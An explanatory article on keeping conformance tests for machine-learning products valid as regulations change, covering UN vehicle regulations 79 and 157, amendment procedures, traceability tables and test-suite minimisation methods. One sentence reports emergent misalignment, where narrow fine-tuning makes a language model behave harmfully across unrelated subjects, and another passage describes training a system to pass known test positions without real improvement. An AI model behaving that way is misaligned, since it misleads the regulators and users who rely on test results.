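# Keeping regulatory tests for AI systems valid when the rules change

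## What conformance tests are and why they go out of date

A conformance test is a test whose result counts as evidence that a system meets a stated legal or technical requirement. Vehicle authorities have run such tests on steering, brakes and lamps for decades. Regulators now also deal with products whose behaviour comes largely from machine learning, such as cars that park themselves and chatbots that answer questions about medicines. Engineers train this software on examples instead of writing out every rule it follows.

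Even a test suite (a set of tests) that works well at first will lose value as lawmakers amend the rules, developers update the systems, and people learn what the tests contain.

### From a legal sentence to a verdict

Automated valet parking illustrates every step from law to test verdict. The driver leaves the car at a drop-off point, and the car drives itself to a parking space. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added technical rules and a list of test scenarios for this function to EU law in March 2026.

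A conformance test starts with a requirement. Under the new rules, the parking function must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross, or stand in the vehicle's path in the direction of driving. Nobody can test this requirement as written, because "all collisions" covers an endless number of situations. Someone has to turn it into a condition that an observer can measure. *Tailoring Requirements Engineering for Responsible AI* (Maalej, Pham and Chazette, 2023) gives an everyday example of the same step, replacing "the system should be usable" with a limit on how long a user may take to complete a given task.

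For parking, the regulation narrows the duty to something that can be tested on a track. The car must detect the "smallest relevant object" on its path, stop before it, and drive on once the path is clear. The manufacturer specifies this object, defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the function can detect and react to. The test differs depending on whether the dummy is the size of a toddler or a ten-year-old, so an authority has reason to examine the manufacturer's declaration before it examines the car.

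The test input is the situation that testers present to the system. The regulation lists eight places to put the object, if the site has them, including the middle of the path behind a curve, the centre of a parking space, and the first metre of flat floor after a ramp. Testers then record the behaviour, such as the car's speed over time, where it stopped, whether it touched the object and when it moved off again.

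The pass criterion, which software testers call the oracle, is the rule for deciding whether recorded behaviour passes or fails. Here the regulation leaves the criterion to the approval authority. One authority might pass any car that stops without contact, while another might also require a gap of 30 centimetres. A car that stops 5 centimetres short would then pass under the first authority's criterion and fail under the second's. The result also covers only one vehicle at eight positions, and the test alone does not justify extending it to "all collisions".

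Lawmakers sometimes impose a duty before anyone has agreed how to test it. For example, UN Regulation 79, on steering, covers remote control parking. The UK government's automated-vehicle unit, CCAV, describes this as a system that lets a driver stand outside the car and hold down a button while the car manoeuvres at very low speed. In the version of the regulation that the Australian Government (2018) adopted into national law, a parking system that controls the accelerator or brakes must detect an obstacle and stop the car immediately. Until uniform test procedures exist, a footnote requires the manufacturer to supply documents and supporting evidence. The manufacturer then discusses these with the test organisation.

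### Benchmarks, audits and safety cases

A capability benchmark measures how well a system performs a task, usually so that people can compare systems or track progress. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) cites ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, as a way for governments to track computer vision. A low ImageNet score is not a legal violation, and the pictures could be used in a conformance test only after someone had linked them to a requirement and set a passing score.

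An audit examines documents, processes and organisations. In the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance systems covers the audit and physical tests in separate annexes. Usage varies, though. Whittlestone and Clark use "audit" for the 2018 project Gender Shades, which was a test in the terms used here because it measured how well commercial vision systems worked for people of different genders and skin types.

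A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Conformance results can be part of that evidence. For the parking car, the safety case would have to include reasons for treating eight successful stops as evidence about the rest of the car park.

### Approval before sale and self-certification

Type approval is an authority's approval of a product design before sale, valid for every unit made to that design. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *What is Vehicle Type Approval?* describes the British system, in which a public body (the approval authority) grants the approval and a test organisation (the technical service) does the testing. The agency holds both roles in the UK. To get approval, the manufacturer must also show that later production will keep matching the tested samples. The agency notes elsewhere that testers record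 the product's specification and that the approval covers only that specification, which is awkward for a product whose software changes every few weeks.

The United States uses self-certification instead of type approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles and must exercise "reasonable care" in doing so, according to the *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. NHTSA still does its own testing, and has run a compliance programme since 1968. In its *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment*, it argues that self-certification saves time and money because manufacturers avoid the lengthy government testing that type approval involves.

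Under type approval, a product must pass the test suite before it can be sold, so a late or slow suite delays sales. Under self-certification, makers judge compliance themselves, which is presumably one reason US law requires each safety standard to be "stated in objective terms". A pass criterion left to an authority's discretion, as in the European parking rules, would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

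### Why learned systems are harder to test

Machine learning breaks two assumptions that *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) identifies in conventional testing: that the same input gives the same output, and that there is a clear way to tell a right output from a wrong one.

A pass criterion is easy to write when the correct answers are known, as they are for the small program in *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) that decides whether a year is a leap year. For most real programs, the correct answers are hard to work out. Learned components are more difficult because, as *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) notes, they have no complete specification. Engineers train a pedestrian detector, for example, because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make a pedestrian. Text is harder still. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*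 (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) observes that an AI agent, a language model that takes actions through software tools, may give several different and equally acceptable answers to one query. A pass criterion has to accept all of them and still catch real failures.

Outputs also vary between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten repeats of the same coding test for each of twelve set-ups. With the randomness setting at zero, which in theory makes a model deterministic, one agent solved 18.2% of the tasks in its worst run and 21.4% in its best. If a regulator had set the pass mark at 20%, that agent could have passed or failed depending on the run. A parking car's results can also vary, because the light and the dust on the camera differ slightly each time.

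When a conventional program fails a test, a programmer can look for the faulty line and correct it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) contrasts this with a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. If the network mistakes a cat for a dog, there is no faulty line to find, only many parameters whose individual meanings nobody knows. The usual remedy is more training, which can also change behaviour unrelated to the mistake. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes how further training a language model on one narrow task can produce harmful behaviour across many unrelated subjects. This effect is known as emergent misalignment, and researchers still disagree about why it happens. A developer's account of what an update was meant to change is therefore a poor guide to what needs testing again.

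Regulators often have only black-box access to a system, which means they can give it inputs and see its outputs but cannot see its code, weights (the parameters set during training) or training data. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), from NTIA, the US telecommunications and information agency, reports that several federal regulators see opacity as an obstacle to judging whether automated systems comply with the law. More access would help, but only to a degree, since even the makers of the cat-and-dog network find it hard to understand.

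### The three changes that age a suite

**The rule changes.** GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 15 to the 03 series of amendments* (2025) records a small case from UN Regulation 79. In March 2026 the UN's vehicle forum voted, by 34 to none, to let a driver slow or stop a remote parking manoeuvre sooner than the system otherwise would. Suppose an existing test counts any such early slowdown as a fault. From the date the change applies, that test fails cars for lawful behaviour. The tests for stopping at an obstacle, meanwhile, are as good as before. So the regulator needs to find the tests that depend on the amended clause, rewrite those, and leave the others alone. (How an amendment takes effect, and for which vehicles, is a matter of procedure that varies with the type of amendment.)

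**The system changes.** "AI systems are not static products", as Whittlestone and Clark put it, and an update that improves a system on average can still break things that used to work. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared older and newer versions of open language models. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one older model correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor chose the howler monkey. On a set of 164 programming problems, the older models solved between 43 and 125. In each of five updates, the newer version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved, a loss of at least 8%. The models were small by current standards and gave one answer per question, so the rate may not carry over to larger systems, but an average score would hide such losses in a model of any size.

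Here the regulator should keep the tests as they are and run them again. A regression test is a test rerun after a change to check that previously acceptable behaviour is still acceptable, and it works only if the test itself has not changed. The law leaves room for judgement about when to rerun tests. Under UN Regulation 79, the maker must notify the authority of every modification to the vehicle type, and the authority may accept that the change is unlikely to do appreciable harm or call for a further test report.

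**Knowledge of the test spreads.** Anyone can read the eight object positions in the European parking rules. An engineering team could collect thousands of camera images from exactly those positions and train until the car stops every time, without making it any more likely to stop for a child who steps out between two parked vans. Raising a test result without a matching improvement in what the test is meant to measure is called gaming, even if nobody meant to cheat. Makers are supposed to prepare for published tests. Rerunning the suite would not reveal the problem, because the car would pass again, and the legal text needs no correction. Hidden tests, whose exact content the developer has not seen, help. The European rules partly provide this, since the authority may demand extra scenarios and testers must place certain hard-to-detect objects at random in the car's path.

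A regulator who confuses these remedies can do harm. For example, replacing the tests when the software is updated guards against gaming, but the regulator then can't tell whether a worse result came from the software or the tests.

### The pull towards a small suite, and against it

The most obvious reason to keep a test suite small is money. Robot experiments need a physical site and support for hardware, which Whittlestone and Clark note will inevitably break during testing. Software tests cost less per run, but the costs add up. The twelve coding set-ups mentioned above took 60,000 recorded attempts. Time also matters, because a suite that takes three months to run is of little use for a system that its maker updates monthly. A small suite is also easier to keep unchanged, which lets an authority compare this year's car with last year's, or one maker's car with another's.

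Covering more conditions, however, multiplies the number of tests. The European parking list has seventeen scenarios, and the stop-for-an-object scenario alone has eight positions. If we added, for illustration, three levels of light, a wet and a dry floor, and four sizes of dummy, that one scenario would become 192 tests, or 1,920 drives at ten runs each. No authority will do that for every update, so it has to leave out most combinations, with little guidance on which to choose. Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted standard for deciding when a test suite for AI agents is adequate, so practitioners rely on their own judgement for each project.

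A regulator can reduce the conflict by keeping more tests than it runs. The test pool is every test it holds, whether or not it is in use, and the active suite is the part of the pool it runs for a given version of the rules. The regulator must still consider how predictable the tests are. A short, fixed suite is the easiest to memorize. Placing objects at random makes a test hard to prepare for, but it also makes results hard to compare, since one car may get an easier placement than another.

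## How vehicle approval law introduces new rules

Since at least 1958, vehicle authorities have been changing the rules for products already on sale. That year, governments concluded a treaty in Geneva on approving vehicles and their parts, now known as the 1958 Agreement. Its members, which the treaty calls contracting parties, include most European countries, the EU itself, Japan, Australia and South Africa. The current text (United Nations, 2016) took effect in September 2017. It sets out how a country grants an approval, when other countries must accept it, and what happens to the approval when the rules change.

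### One approval, many countries

A carmaker that wants to sell a model in thirty member countries applies for type approval in only one of them. It sends that country's approval authority a description of the design and a representative car for testing against the relevant UN regulation. After approval, the carmaker certifies that every car it sells is identical to the approved one.

Other members that apply the same regulation must accept the approval "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking". Members choose which regulations to apply. They can keep their own national rules, but must accept a UN approval as an alternative.

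Cars that pass a lenient test in one country can therefore reach the roads of all the others. If a country finds that cars do not meet the technical requirements, it tells the authority that granted the approval. That authority has three months, or at most six, to get the fault corrected before it must withdraw the approval. Other countries may ban sales in the meantime.

Recognition is harder for software that has to obey local traffic law. In September 2026, the UN working party on automated vehicles backed an industry proposal on this issue for lane-keeping systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), the first draft would require the authority granting an approval to inform and consult authorities in the other countries concerned at least 30 days beforehand.

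### Supplements and series of amendments

Amendments pass in two stages. Members that apply the regulation first vote on the amendment, and four-fifths of those present and voting must agree. The UN then notifies all the members that apply the regulation, and the amendment is adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. For one supplement to UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* records that 39 of the 58 members applying the regulation were present and all voted in favour. Thirty-two votes would have been enough, and twelve later objections would have stopped it. An adopted amendment also binds the members that objected, unless they give a year's notice and stop applying the regulation altogether.

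New regulations go through the same stages, with all members taking part. (A draft on automated driving systems, numbered 185, has been in its six-month objection period since 30 July 2026, according to the United Nations (2026).)

An amendment's effect on existing approvals depends on its type. Japan and the European Commission explained the types in draft guidelines published by UNECE (2005), the UN commission that hosts the vehicle forum. The forum has since revised the guidelines but kept the basic division into types.

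A **supplement** clarifies a test procedure without adding requirements, or permits something the drafters had not foreseen. Existing approvals stay valid, and other countries must keep recognising them. The approval mark on the car does not change. The supplement normally applies to every approval procedure that starts after it takes effect.

A **series of amendments** changes what a vehicle must do to get an approval. Even a minor technical change needs a new series if it adds a requirement. The series number goes into the approval mark so that officials can tell new approvals from old ones. Old approvals can remain valid but become of little use for exports, because other countries may stop accepting them as soon as the series takes effect, unless the amendment gives a later date.

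A corrigendum corrects an error in the text, and the corrected wording legally counts as having been there from the start.

A full description of a test needs the supplement number as well as the series number, because a supplement can change the test procedure while the mark on the car stays the same. The draft guidelines suggested giving manufacturers time to prepare when this happens. The 1958 Agreement also treats a regulation before and after any amendment as separate versions.

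### Dates for new types and for new cars

A new series normally comes with transitional provisions, which spread its effects over several years. The draft guidelines describe these dates:

- The date of entry into force, when manufacturers can first apply for approval under the new rules.
- A date after which authorities grant new approvals only under the new rules.
- A date after which countries may refuse old approvals. An amendment can set one date for national approval of vehicle types and another for the first registration of individual cars.
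- Optionally, a date on which old approvals cease to be valid.

The difference between types and registrations matters because a carmaker may build the same model for six or seven years. Suppose it launches a model in 2022, and a new series sets a date of 2023 for new types and 2027 for first registrations. The 2023 date doesn't affect the model. From the 2027 date, a country may refuse to register newly built cars of that model, though identical cars registered earlier stay on the road.

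The 2017 revision of the treaty weakened the second date on the list. Authorities may now keep issuing approvals under older versions regardless of the transitional provisions, but other members need not accept those approvals. This accommodates countries that are not ready for the newest requirements.

The treaty also allows exemptions for technology that the existing rules did not anticipate. If such technology is incompatible with a requirement, an authority can ask the other members applying the regulation for permission to grant an exemption approval. Four-fifths of those voting must agree.

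### When the car or the factory changes

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), like UN Regulation 79, requires a carmaker to report every modification to an approved type. It gives the authority three ways to respond. The authority can require a new approval. If it expects the change to do no appreciable harm, it can issue revised pages for the file, which the regulation calls a revision. It can also extend the existing approval, for example because the change calls for further tests.

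A carmaker may also use an extension to move an existing model to newer rules by asking for approval under a later series, but it does not have to. Authorities must keep granting extensions under the older versions, so a carmaker can modify a car in 2026 and have it tested against requirements from 2021.

Later cars must keep matching the one that passed, a requirement known as conformity of production. The authority may accept a certificate under ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, as evidence that the maker has procedures for this. The authority and the maker also agree on a written control plan with tests or other checks at set intervals, and the maker keeps the results. Under Regulation 157, the authority can inspect these controls at any time and normally does so every two years.

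These checks compare production with the approved type, so a newer series of amendments does not by itself make them stricter. They probably catch fewer problems in software than in brakes, because every copy of a program is the same and a factory is more likely to misalign a camera than to install different code by accident.

### Regulation 157: from traffic jams to motorway speeds

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems, is an example of how this works for an automated system. While active, the system drives the car, steering and controlling its speed for long periods without driver input, but the driver must take over when prompted. It works only on roads that prohibit pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic.

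The United Nations sent the draft to governments on 22 July 2020, and the regulation took effect exactly six months later. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, which in practice limited its use to traffic jams. It covered only passenger cars because, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters had a deadline to meet. Three supplements followed within eighteen months, and the third, in June 2022, extended the regulation to goods vehicles.

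The 01 series of amendments, which took effect on 4 January 2023, raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes. Under the logic of the draft guidelines, a higher speed limit alone might have fitted into a supplement because it permits something new, but the 01 series also added duties, which require a new series.

Its transitional provisions set two later dates, 1 September 2023 and 1 September 2027. Take three imaginary cars:

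- Car A got its approval under the original version in June 2023. Every member applying the regulation must accept that approval until 1 September 2027.
- Car B got the same approval in October 2023. The authority was entitled to grant it, but no other country has to accept it.
- Car C has an approval under the 01 series. Every member applying the regulation has had to accept such approvals since 4 January 2023.

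New types thus had just under eight months before an old-style approval lost its guaranteed recognition, and existing types had four years and eight months. The regulation does not set a separate date for registering individual cars, so whether newly built copies of Car A can be registered after September 2027 will depend on national law and on whether their maker has moved them to the 01 series.

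### Which tests survived

The table compares the tests in the original version, as amended by the first supplement (United Nations, *UN Regulation No. 157*, 2022), with those in the 01 series.

| Test | Original version | 01 series |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the lane | At least 5 minutes | 5 minutes for systems limited to 60 km/h; for faster ones, long enough to assess lane keeping |
| Stopping for an obstacle | Eight set-ups | Same eight, but the crossing pedestrian only at car speeds up to 60 km/h |
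| Following another vehicle | Six conditions, including hard braking by the vehicle in front | Same |
| Another vehicle cutting in | Four conditions | Same |
| Obstacle revealed when the vehicle in front swerves | Five set-ups | Same |
| Detecting other road users | Front and sides | Same, plus the rear and a wider area for systems that change lanes, and other cars' indicators if the system can read them |
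| Changing lanes | None | Seven set-ups, only for systems that change lanes |
| Ignoring a harmless object | None | Three set-ups |
| Driving in real traffic | Seven points to assess | 33 listed situations, 20 of them mandatory |

The later version keeps all six kinds of track test from the original. Three have the same list of conditions as before, and the other three changed in places. It also adds lane-change tests and a false-alarm test, in which the car must not brake hard for something like a manhole lid or a small branch. The false-alarm test applies to every system, including one that still drives no faster than 60 km/h.

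However, a requirement can change greatly even when its wording stays the same. In both versions, the car must avoid a stationary obstacle at speeds up to the maximum its maker specifies. That maximum was previously limited to 60 km/h and can now be as high as 130 km/h. Braking at a steady 5 metres per second squared, a car needs about 28 metres to stop from 60 km/h and about 130 metres from 130 km/h. The 01 series accordingly requires the sensors to have a forward range of at least 46 metres at the lower speed and 150 metres at the higher one. An authority could reasonably compare the obstacle results of two cars limited to 60 km/h, even if they were approved under different versions, but it could not compare either result with a pass at 130 km/h.

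The crossing pedestrian test changed in the opposite direction. The original version made this test compulsory over the system's full speed range. Above 60 km/h, it is now one of the extra scenarios that an authority may add if it sees a reason to, presumably because pedestrians should not be on these roads. The list of extra scenarios no longer includes one in which traffic speeds up again and all vehicles are moving faster than 60 km/h. That scenario had a clear purpose while the system had to stop working at that speed.

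The drive in real traffic changed most. Under the original version, testers assessed broad points such as whether the vehicle obeyed traffic rules and responded to other road users. The 01 series replaced these with specific situations, including a lorry in front, at least three encounters with road signs that require a reaction, and at least ten approaches to stop-and-go traffic. Tunnels and roadworks, which had been optional, became recommended parts of the drive. Passing the track tests before the drive was previously recommended and is now compulsory.

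An amendment can also change a verdict without touching the test descriptions at all. In both versions the pass criteria come solely from the technical requirements in the main text. The original version, for instance, has a formula for when the car must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in. The car must do so if the time to collision, measured as the other vehicle enters the lane, is greater than

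v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v is the speed difference in metres per second. The other vehicle must also have been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds. With a speed difference of 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the threshold is about 1.18 seconds. If a car hits a vehicle that cut in with 1.1 seconds to spare, it has not broken this requirement. Suppose that an amendment replaced the 6 with a 7, on the grounds that cars can brake harder. The threshold would fall to 1.06 seconds, and the same collision would become a failure.

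Even two cars approved under the same full version number may have faced rather different tests. Both versions let testers choose speeds, distances and similar settings, which they must record so that others can repeat the test. The 01 series narrowed this freedom somewhat by requiring authorities to include some difficult cases and some unavoidable collisions, where such cases exist. Authorities still decide how to classify the difficulty.

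### The 1998 Agreement and US self-certification

The United States takes part in the UN's vehicle work through another treaty, the 1998 Agreement, which produces global technical regulations. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) describes the procedure for a draft on automated driving. After a working party approves the draft, the vehicle forum votes on it and lists it as a global technical regulation. Each member should then start its own process for writing some or all of the text into national law. A member that decides it cannot do so sends the forum its reason in writing.

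Under the 1958 Agreement, an amendment to a regulation binds the members that apply it once the objection period has passed. Under the 1998 Agreement, a vote does not change carmakers' duties until a country changes its own law. NHTSA, for example, asked the American public whether the draft conflicted with existing US safety standards and how it might affect innovation. Two countries could adopt different parts of the same global regulation in different years. A test result would then have to name the national rule and its date, because the global regulation's number would not be enough to identify the requirements for the car.

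The United States uses self-certification, which the 1958 Agreement recognises as an alternative to type approval. Under self-certification, there is no approval to extend when a car changes, and no approval number to show which version of the rules applied. An agency that buys a car for testing has to find out which version applied some other way, such as from the car's manufacture date.

### What it costs to keep old versions alive

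Each approval under the 1958 Agreement is granted under a particular version of a regulation. The sample approval mark in Regulation 157 has the number 012439, and the first two digits show that the car met the 01 series of amendments. A statement that a car passed Regulation 157 is incomplete without that series number. A regulator testing chatbots could do the same with little effort by recording, with every result, the versions of the rule and the test suite in use.

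Maintaining the versions takes more work. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/563* (2026) lists the proposals for a vote in March 2026, including separate supplements to four series of the regulation on heavy-vehicle brakes and four series of the regulation on fitting lights. The list for June, in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026), has supplements to five versions of the pedestrian safety regulation. The drafters can't simply paste the same text into each version. One of the working documents behind the March supplements to the 14 and 15 series on brakes does not appear behind those to the 12 and 13 series, so somebody had to decide how far back each change should go.

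Regulation 157 has the same problem on a smaller scale. In September 2026 the working party sent forward an eighth supplement to the original version and a seventh to the 01 series, for a vote in March 2027, more than three years after the original version lost its guaranteed recognition for new types. Errors also have to be corrected in each version. For example, the clause on modifications in both versions requires that "the foot controls still meet the requirements". This looks like a leftover from some other regulation, and removing it would take two amendments.

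A test body has less work than the number of documents suggests, because most of the track tests for Regulation 157 serve both versions, with some differences in speed and duration. An authority that keeps the tests in one pool needs separate entries only where the versions differ. However, it needs to check every correction to a shared test against both versions, and its staff have to know which version they are applying.

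The more serious problem is safety. Until September 2027, countries must accept approvals for cars that never had to pass the false-alarm test. If the test prevents accidents, some that it would have prevented will happen because the old approvals are still valid.

The first argument for keeping earlier approvals valid after an amendment is legal certainty. A carmaker that designed a car to meet the published rules, paid for the tests and passed them needs to know that a vote in Geneva will not immediately make its stock unsaleable. Buyers and importers rely on the approval as well. If every amendment cancelled all earlier approvals, the authorities would also face a queue of retests each time and might become reluctant to amend the rules.

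Another reason is that manufacturers need time to supply conforming vehicles, as UNECE's draft guidelines note. The detection ranges in Regulation 157 are an example. A car whose sensors detect objects only 50 metres ahead cannot meet a 150-metre requirement through software changes. The manufacturer has to choose new sensors, find room for them, and change the production line.

This reason is weaker when software alone can meet the new rule. A developer that can update every copy of its product overnight still needs some notice to change the product's behaviour, check that nothing else has broken and book the official tests, but it is unlikely to need four years and eight months. A regulator of such products could therefore keep the two-date structure and shorten the gap between the dates to months.

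A regulation could also set a firm date on which old approvals cease to be valid. The draft guidelines provided for this, but Regulation 157 does not use the option. After September 2027, members need not accept approvals under its original version, but authorities must still grant extensions to those approvals indefinitely. Authorities may therefore need the 2021 tests for as long as anyone asks to modify a car approved under that version.

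## Turning requirements into a small set of tests

A single clause in a regulation often contains several duties. Suppose clause 4.1 of a parking regulation reads: "The vehicle shall stop for any object in its path and shall continue without undue delay when the reason for stopping has gone." A car could do the first and fail to do the second, so the clause needs two verdicts. The test body splits it into r1, stopping before an object in the path, and r2, driving on within 30 seconds once the reason for the stop has gone. The clause sets no time limit, so the test body chose 30 seconds to make "undue delay" measurable. It should record that choice so that a manufacturer can dispute it. The test body can stop splitting when each requirement has one pass criterion.

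### The traceability table

A traceability table shows which test covers which clause of which version of the rules. The one below covers the whole invented regulation.

| Requirement | Clause, version | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| r1: stop before an object in the path | 4.1, original | t1, t2 |
| r2: drive on within 30 seconds once the reason for a stop has gone | 4.1, original | t1, t3 |
| r3: switch on the headlights in the dark | 4.2, original | t1, t4 |
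| r4: set off only after the driver completes the hand-over procedure | 4.3, original | t2 |
| r5: alert the car park's operator after standing outside a parking space for two minutes | 4.4, original | t3, t5 |
| r6: never exceed 30 km/h | 4.5, original | t4 |

The pool contains five tests:

- t1: On an unlit level, testers put a dummy in the car's path and take it away once the car has stopped.
- t2: At the brightly lit drop-off point, the driver hands over the car with a dummy standing ten metres ahead.
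- t3: A red signal at a lit ramp holds the car for three minutes and then turns green.
- t4: The car drives down a long, empty, unlit aisle, the only place where it has room to reach 30 km/h.
- t5: Testers cover a camera, which forces the car to stop for good, and wait to see whether it alerts the operator.

In *A Methodology for Controlling the Size of a Test Suite*, Harrold, Gupta and Soffa (1993) explain how to fill in such a table as the suite grows. Whoever writes a test for one requirement also enters it against every other requirement it tests. When tests are based on a program's code, software can record which parts of the program each one runs, but when they are based on a specification, a person has to judge what each one tests and can get it wrong. For example, someone might enter t2 under r2 because the car sets off in it, although it does so after a hand-over, not after a stop.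 A regulator that relied on this entry could keep only t2, t4 and t5 and drop t1 and t3, the two real tests of driving on.

If a requirement has no tests beside it, the suite has a gap, and any test that no longer appears beside a requirement is obsolete. In this table, r4 and r6 each have only one test, so the regulator must keep both t2 and t4.

### The smallest suite that covers everything

Running five tests is easy, but a real pool may hold hundreds. Suite minimisation means finding the fewest tests that still cover every requirement. Yoo and Harman (2007), in *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation*, a survey of the field, give the standard definition. Let T be the pool and r1, …, rn the requirements. For each requirement ri, let Ti be the set of tests any one of which is enough to check it. The task is to find a subset T′ of T that contains at least one test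 from every Ti:

T′ ∩ Ti ≠ ∅ for every i from 1 to n.

Mathematicians call such a subset a hitting set, and the smallest one is the minimal hitting set. In the parking suite, T1 is {t1, t2}, T2 is {t1, t3}, and so on down the table. The minimal hitting set is {t2, t3, t4}. Two tests are not enough, because only t2 covers r4, only t4 covers r6, and neither covers r5.

Five tests have only 32 possible subsets, so a person could check them all. Forty tests have about a trillion, and each further test doubles the number. No known method avoids this kind of growth for every possible pool, because even deciding whether a hitting set of at most k tests exists is NP-complete. This means that a proposed set can be checked quickly, but deciding whether one exists is at least as hard as any other yes-or-no problem whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly.

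Checking an answer is quick here, since it takes one pass down the table. To show that finding an answer is hard, Tallam and Gupta (2005), in *A Concept Analysis Inspired Greedy Algorithm for Test Suite Minimization*, translate the set cover problem, which is already known to be hard, into this one. Given a list of items and some subsets of them, the set cover problem is to find the fewest subsets that together contain every item. Each item becomes a requirement, and each subset becomes a test that covers the corresponding requirements. The smallest test suite then gives the smallest set cover, so a method that quickly found the smallest suite for any pool of tests would also quickly solve any set cover problem.

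This result concerns the worst case, and a regulator's pool may be much easier to minimise. Each test ti has a variable xi that equals 1 if the suite includes the test and 0 if it does not. The task is to minimise x1 + x2 + … + xm, on the condition that for each requirement the variables of its tests add up to at least 1. For r1 the condition is x1 + x2 ≥ 1. This is an integer linear programme, which standard software can solve. The tool in *MINTS* passes minimisation problems to such software and found the smallest suites for a set of real programs within seconds.

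The same form can account for the time or money each test takes, by multiplying each xi by that amount. Suppose t3 blocks a busy ramp for a whole day, while every other test takes an hour. The fastest suite is then t1, t2, t4 and t5, which has one more test than the minimum but takes four hours.

### Greedy selection and its refinements

Before good solvers were common, researchers developed heuristics, quick procedures that usually give a good answer but do not guarantee the best one. They remain useful because a person can follow and check every step.

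Greedy selection repeatedly takes the test that covers the most requirements still uncovered. In the parking suite, which borrows its coverage pattern from an example by Tallam and Gupta, it starts with t1, which covers three requirements. Every other test then adds one new requirement, so the choice between them is arbitrary. If the procedure takes t2, then t3, then t4, it ends with four tests, but t1 is now redundant because t2 covers r1, t3 covers r2 and t4 covers r3. The procedure chose t1 because it covered the most requirements at the start, but the suite needed t2 and t4 regardless of that choice.

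The GE (greedy essential) method avoids this by first taking every essential test, meaning the only test that covers some requirement. Here, it takes t2 for r4 and t4 for r6. Only r2 and r5 remain uncovered, and greedy selection then picks t3, which covers both.

GRE (greedy redundant essential) first removes any test whose requirements are all covered by another test. It removes t5 because t3 covers r5 as well as r2. That leaves t3 as the only test for r5, so t2, t3 and t4 are all essential and the procedure ends.

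The method of Harrold and colleagues, usually called HGS after its inventors' initials, works through the requirements from those with the fewest tests to those with the most. It proceeds as follows:

1. Take every test that is alone beside a requirement (t2 and t4), and mark all the requirements that these tests cover (r1, r3, r4 and r6).
2. Look at the unmarked requirements with two tests each (r2 and r5), and take the test that appears most often among them. This is t3, which appears twice.
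3. Continue with requirements that have three tests, then four, until every requirement is marked. If two tests tie, see which appears more often at the next size up, and if they still tie at the largest size, choose at random.

All three refinements find the best suite here, but none always does. Tallam and Gupta give a seven-test example in which HGS picks a test early and then adds two others that make it redundant. Their own method, delayed greedy, removes dominated tests and sets aside any requirement that is guaranteed to be covered when another one is, before it resorts to greedy selection. For example, it can set aside r1 because every test for r4 also covers r1. The resulting suite is never larger than the one plain greedy selection produces. Chen and Lau (1995) had proposed other alternatives to HGS. Yoo and Harman describe a comparison of GE, GRE and HGS that found no overall winner.

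After using any of these methods, a regulator can also remove redundant tests by checking, for each selected test in turn, whether the rest still cover every requirement. This removes t1 from the greedy result, but in other pools the remaining suite can still be larger than the minimum.

### How many faults a smaller suite misses

A test suite can keep all its coverage and still lose the only test that would have caught a fault. Early experiments gave very different estimates of how often this happens.

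According to Yoo and Harman, Wong and colleagues (1998) found that minimising test suites caused little or no loss in fault detection. Wong's team generated random tests for ten common Unix programs and planted artificial faults in them. They then minimised each suite while keeping its block coverage, the share of the program's code blocks that the tests run. Suites with 90 to 95% block coverage shrank by 44% on average and detected only 1.45% fewer faults. A follow-up, *Test set size minimization and fault detection effectiveness*, used a larger program from the European Space Agency, with real faults from its development logs and tests modelled on real use. The average loss in fault detection was below 7.28%.

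Rothermel, Harrold and colleagues (2002) reported that reduction can "severely" compromise fault detection. They used HGS to reduce test suites for the Siemens programs, a standard collection for testing research. Of 1,000 suites, more than half lost over 50% of their fault detection, and some lost all of it. On the space program, which Wong's group had also used, the average loss was only 8.9%, compared with 18.1% for suites randomly cut to the same size.

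Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the faults and the tests. Every fault in the Rothermel experiments was hard to find, meaning that fewer than a quarter of the tests could detect it, but only 41% of the faults in Wong's first study were that hard to find. Wong's suites also contained a few powerful tests that caught most of the faults, so a reduced suite that keeps those tests will still catch most of them. A regulator should expect results closer to Rothermel's, since a manufacturer will normally have fixed the easily found faults before it applies for approval.

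Both groups judged the reduced suites on known faults in fixed programs, whereas a regulator wants to know what the suite will catch next year. Shi, Gyori and colleagues came closer to answering this in *Evaluating Test-Suite Reduction in Real Software Evolution* (2018). They reduced the test suites of 32 open-source projects as they stood at various dates, then used the projects' records to see what happened afterwards. Their data included 1,478 failed builds (a build is an automatic run of the software and its tests after a change). The four reduction methods (greedy, GE, GRE and HGS) kept about half of the tests.

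The reduced suites missed 21 to 26% of the failed builds if a miss means losing every test that failed, and 45 to 52% if it means losing any of them. The true rate is somewhere in between, because several tests often fail for the same reason. Yet at the time of reduction, the suites missed only 2.7% more artificial faults than the originals. A regulator that checks a suite against artificial faults when reducing it could therefore badly overestimate how many failures it will catch over the following year.

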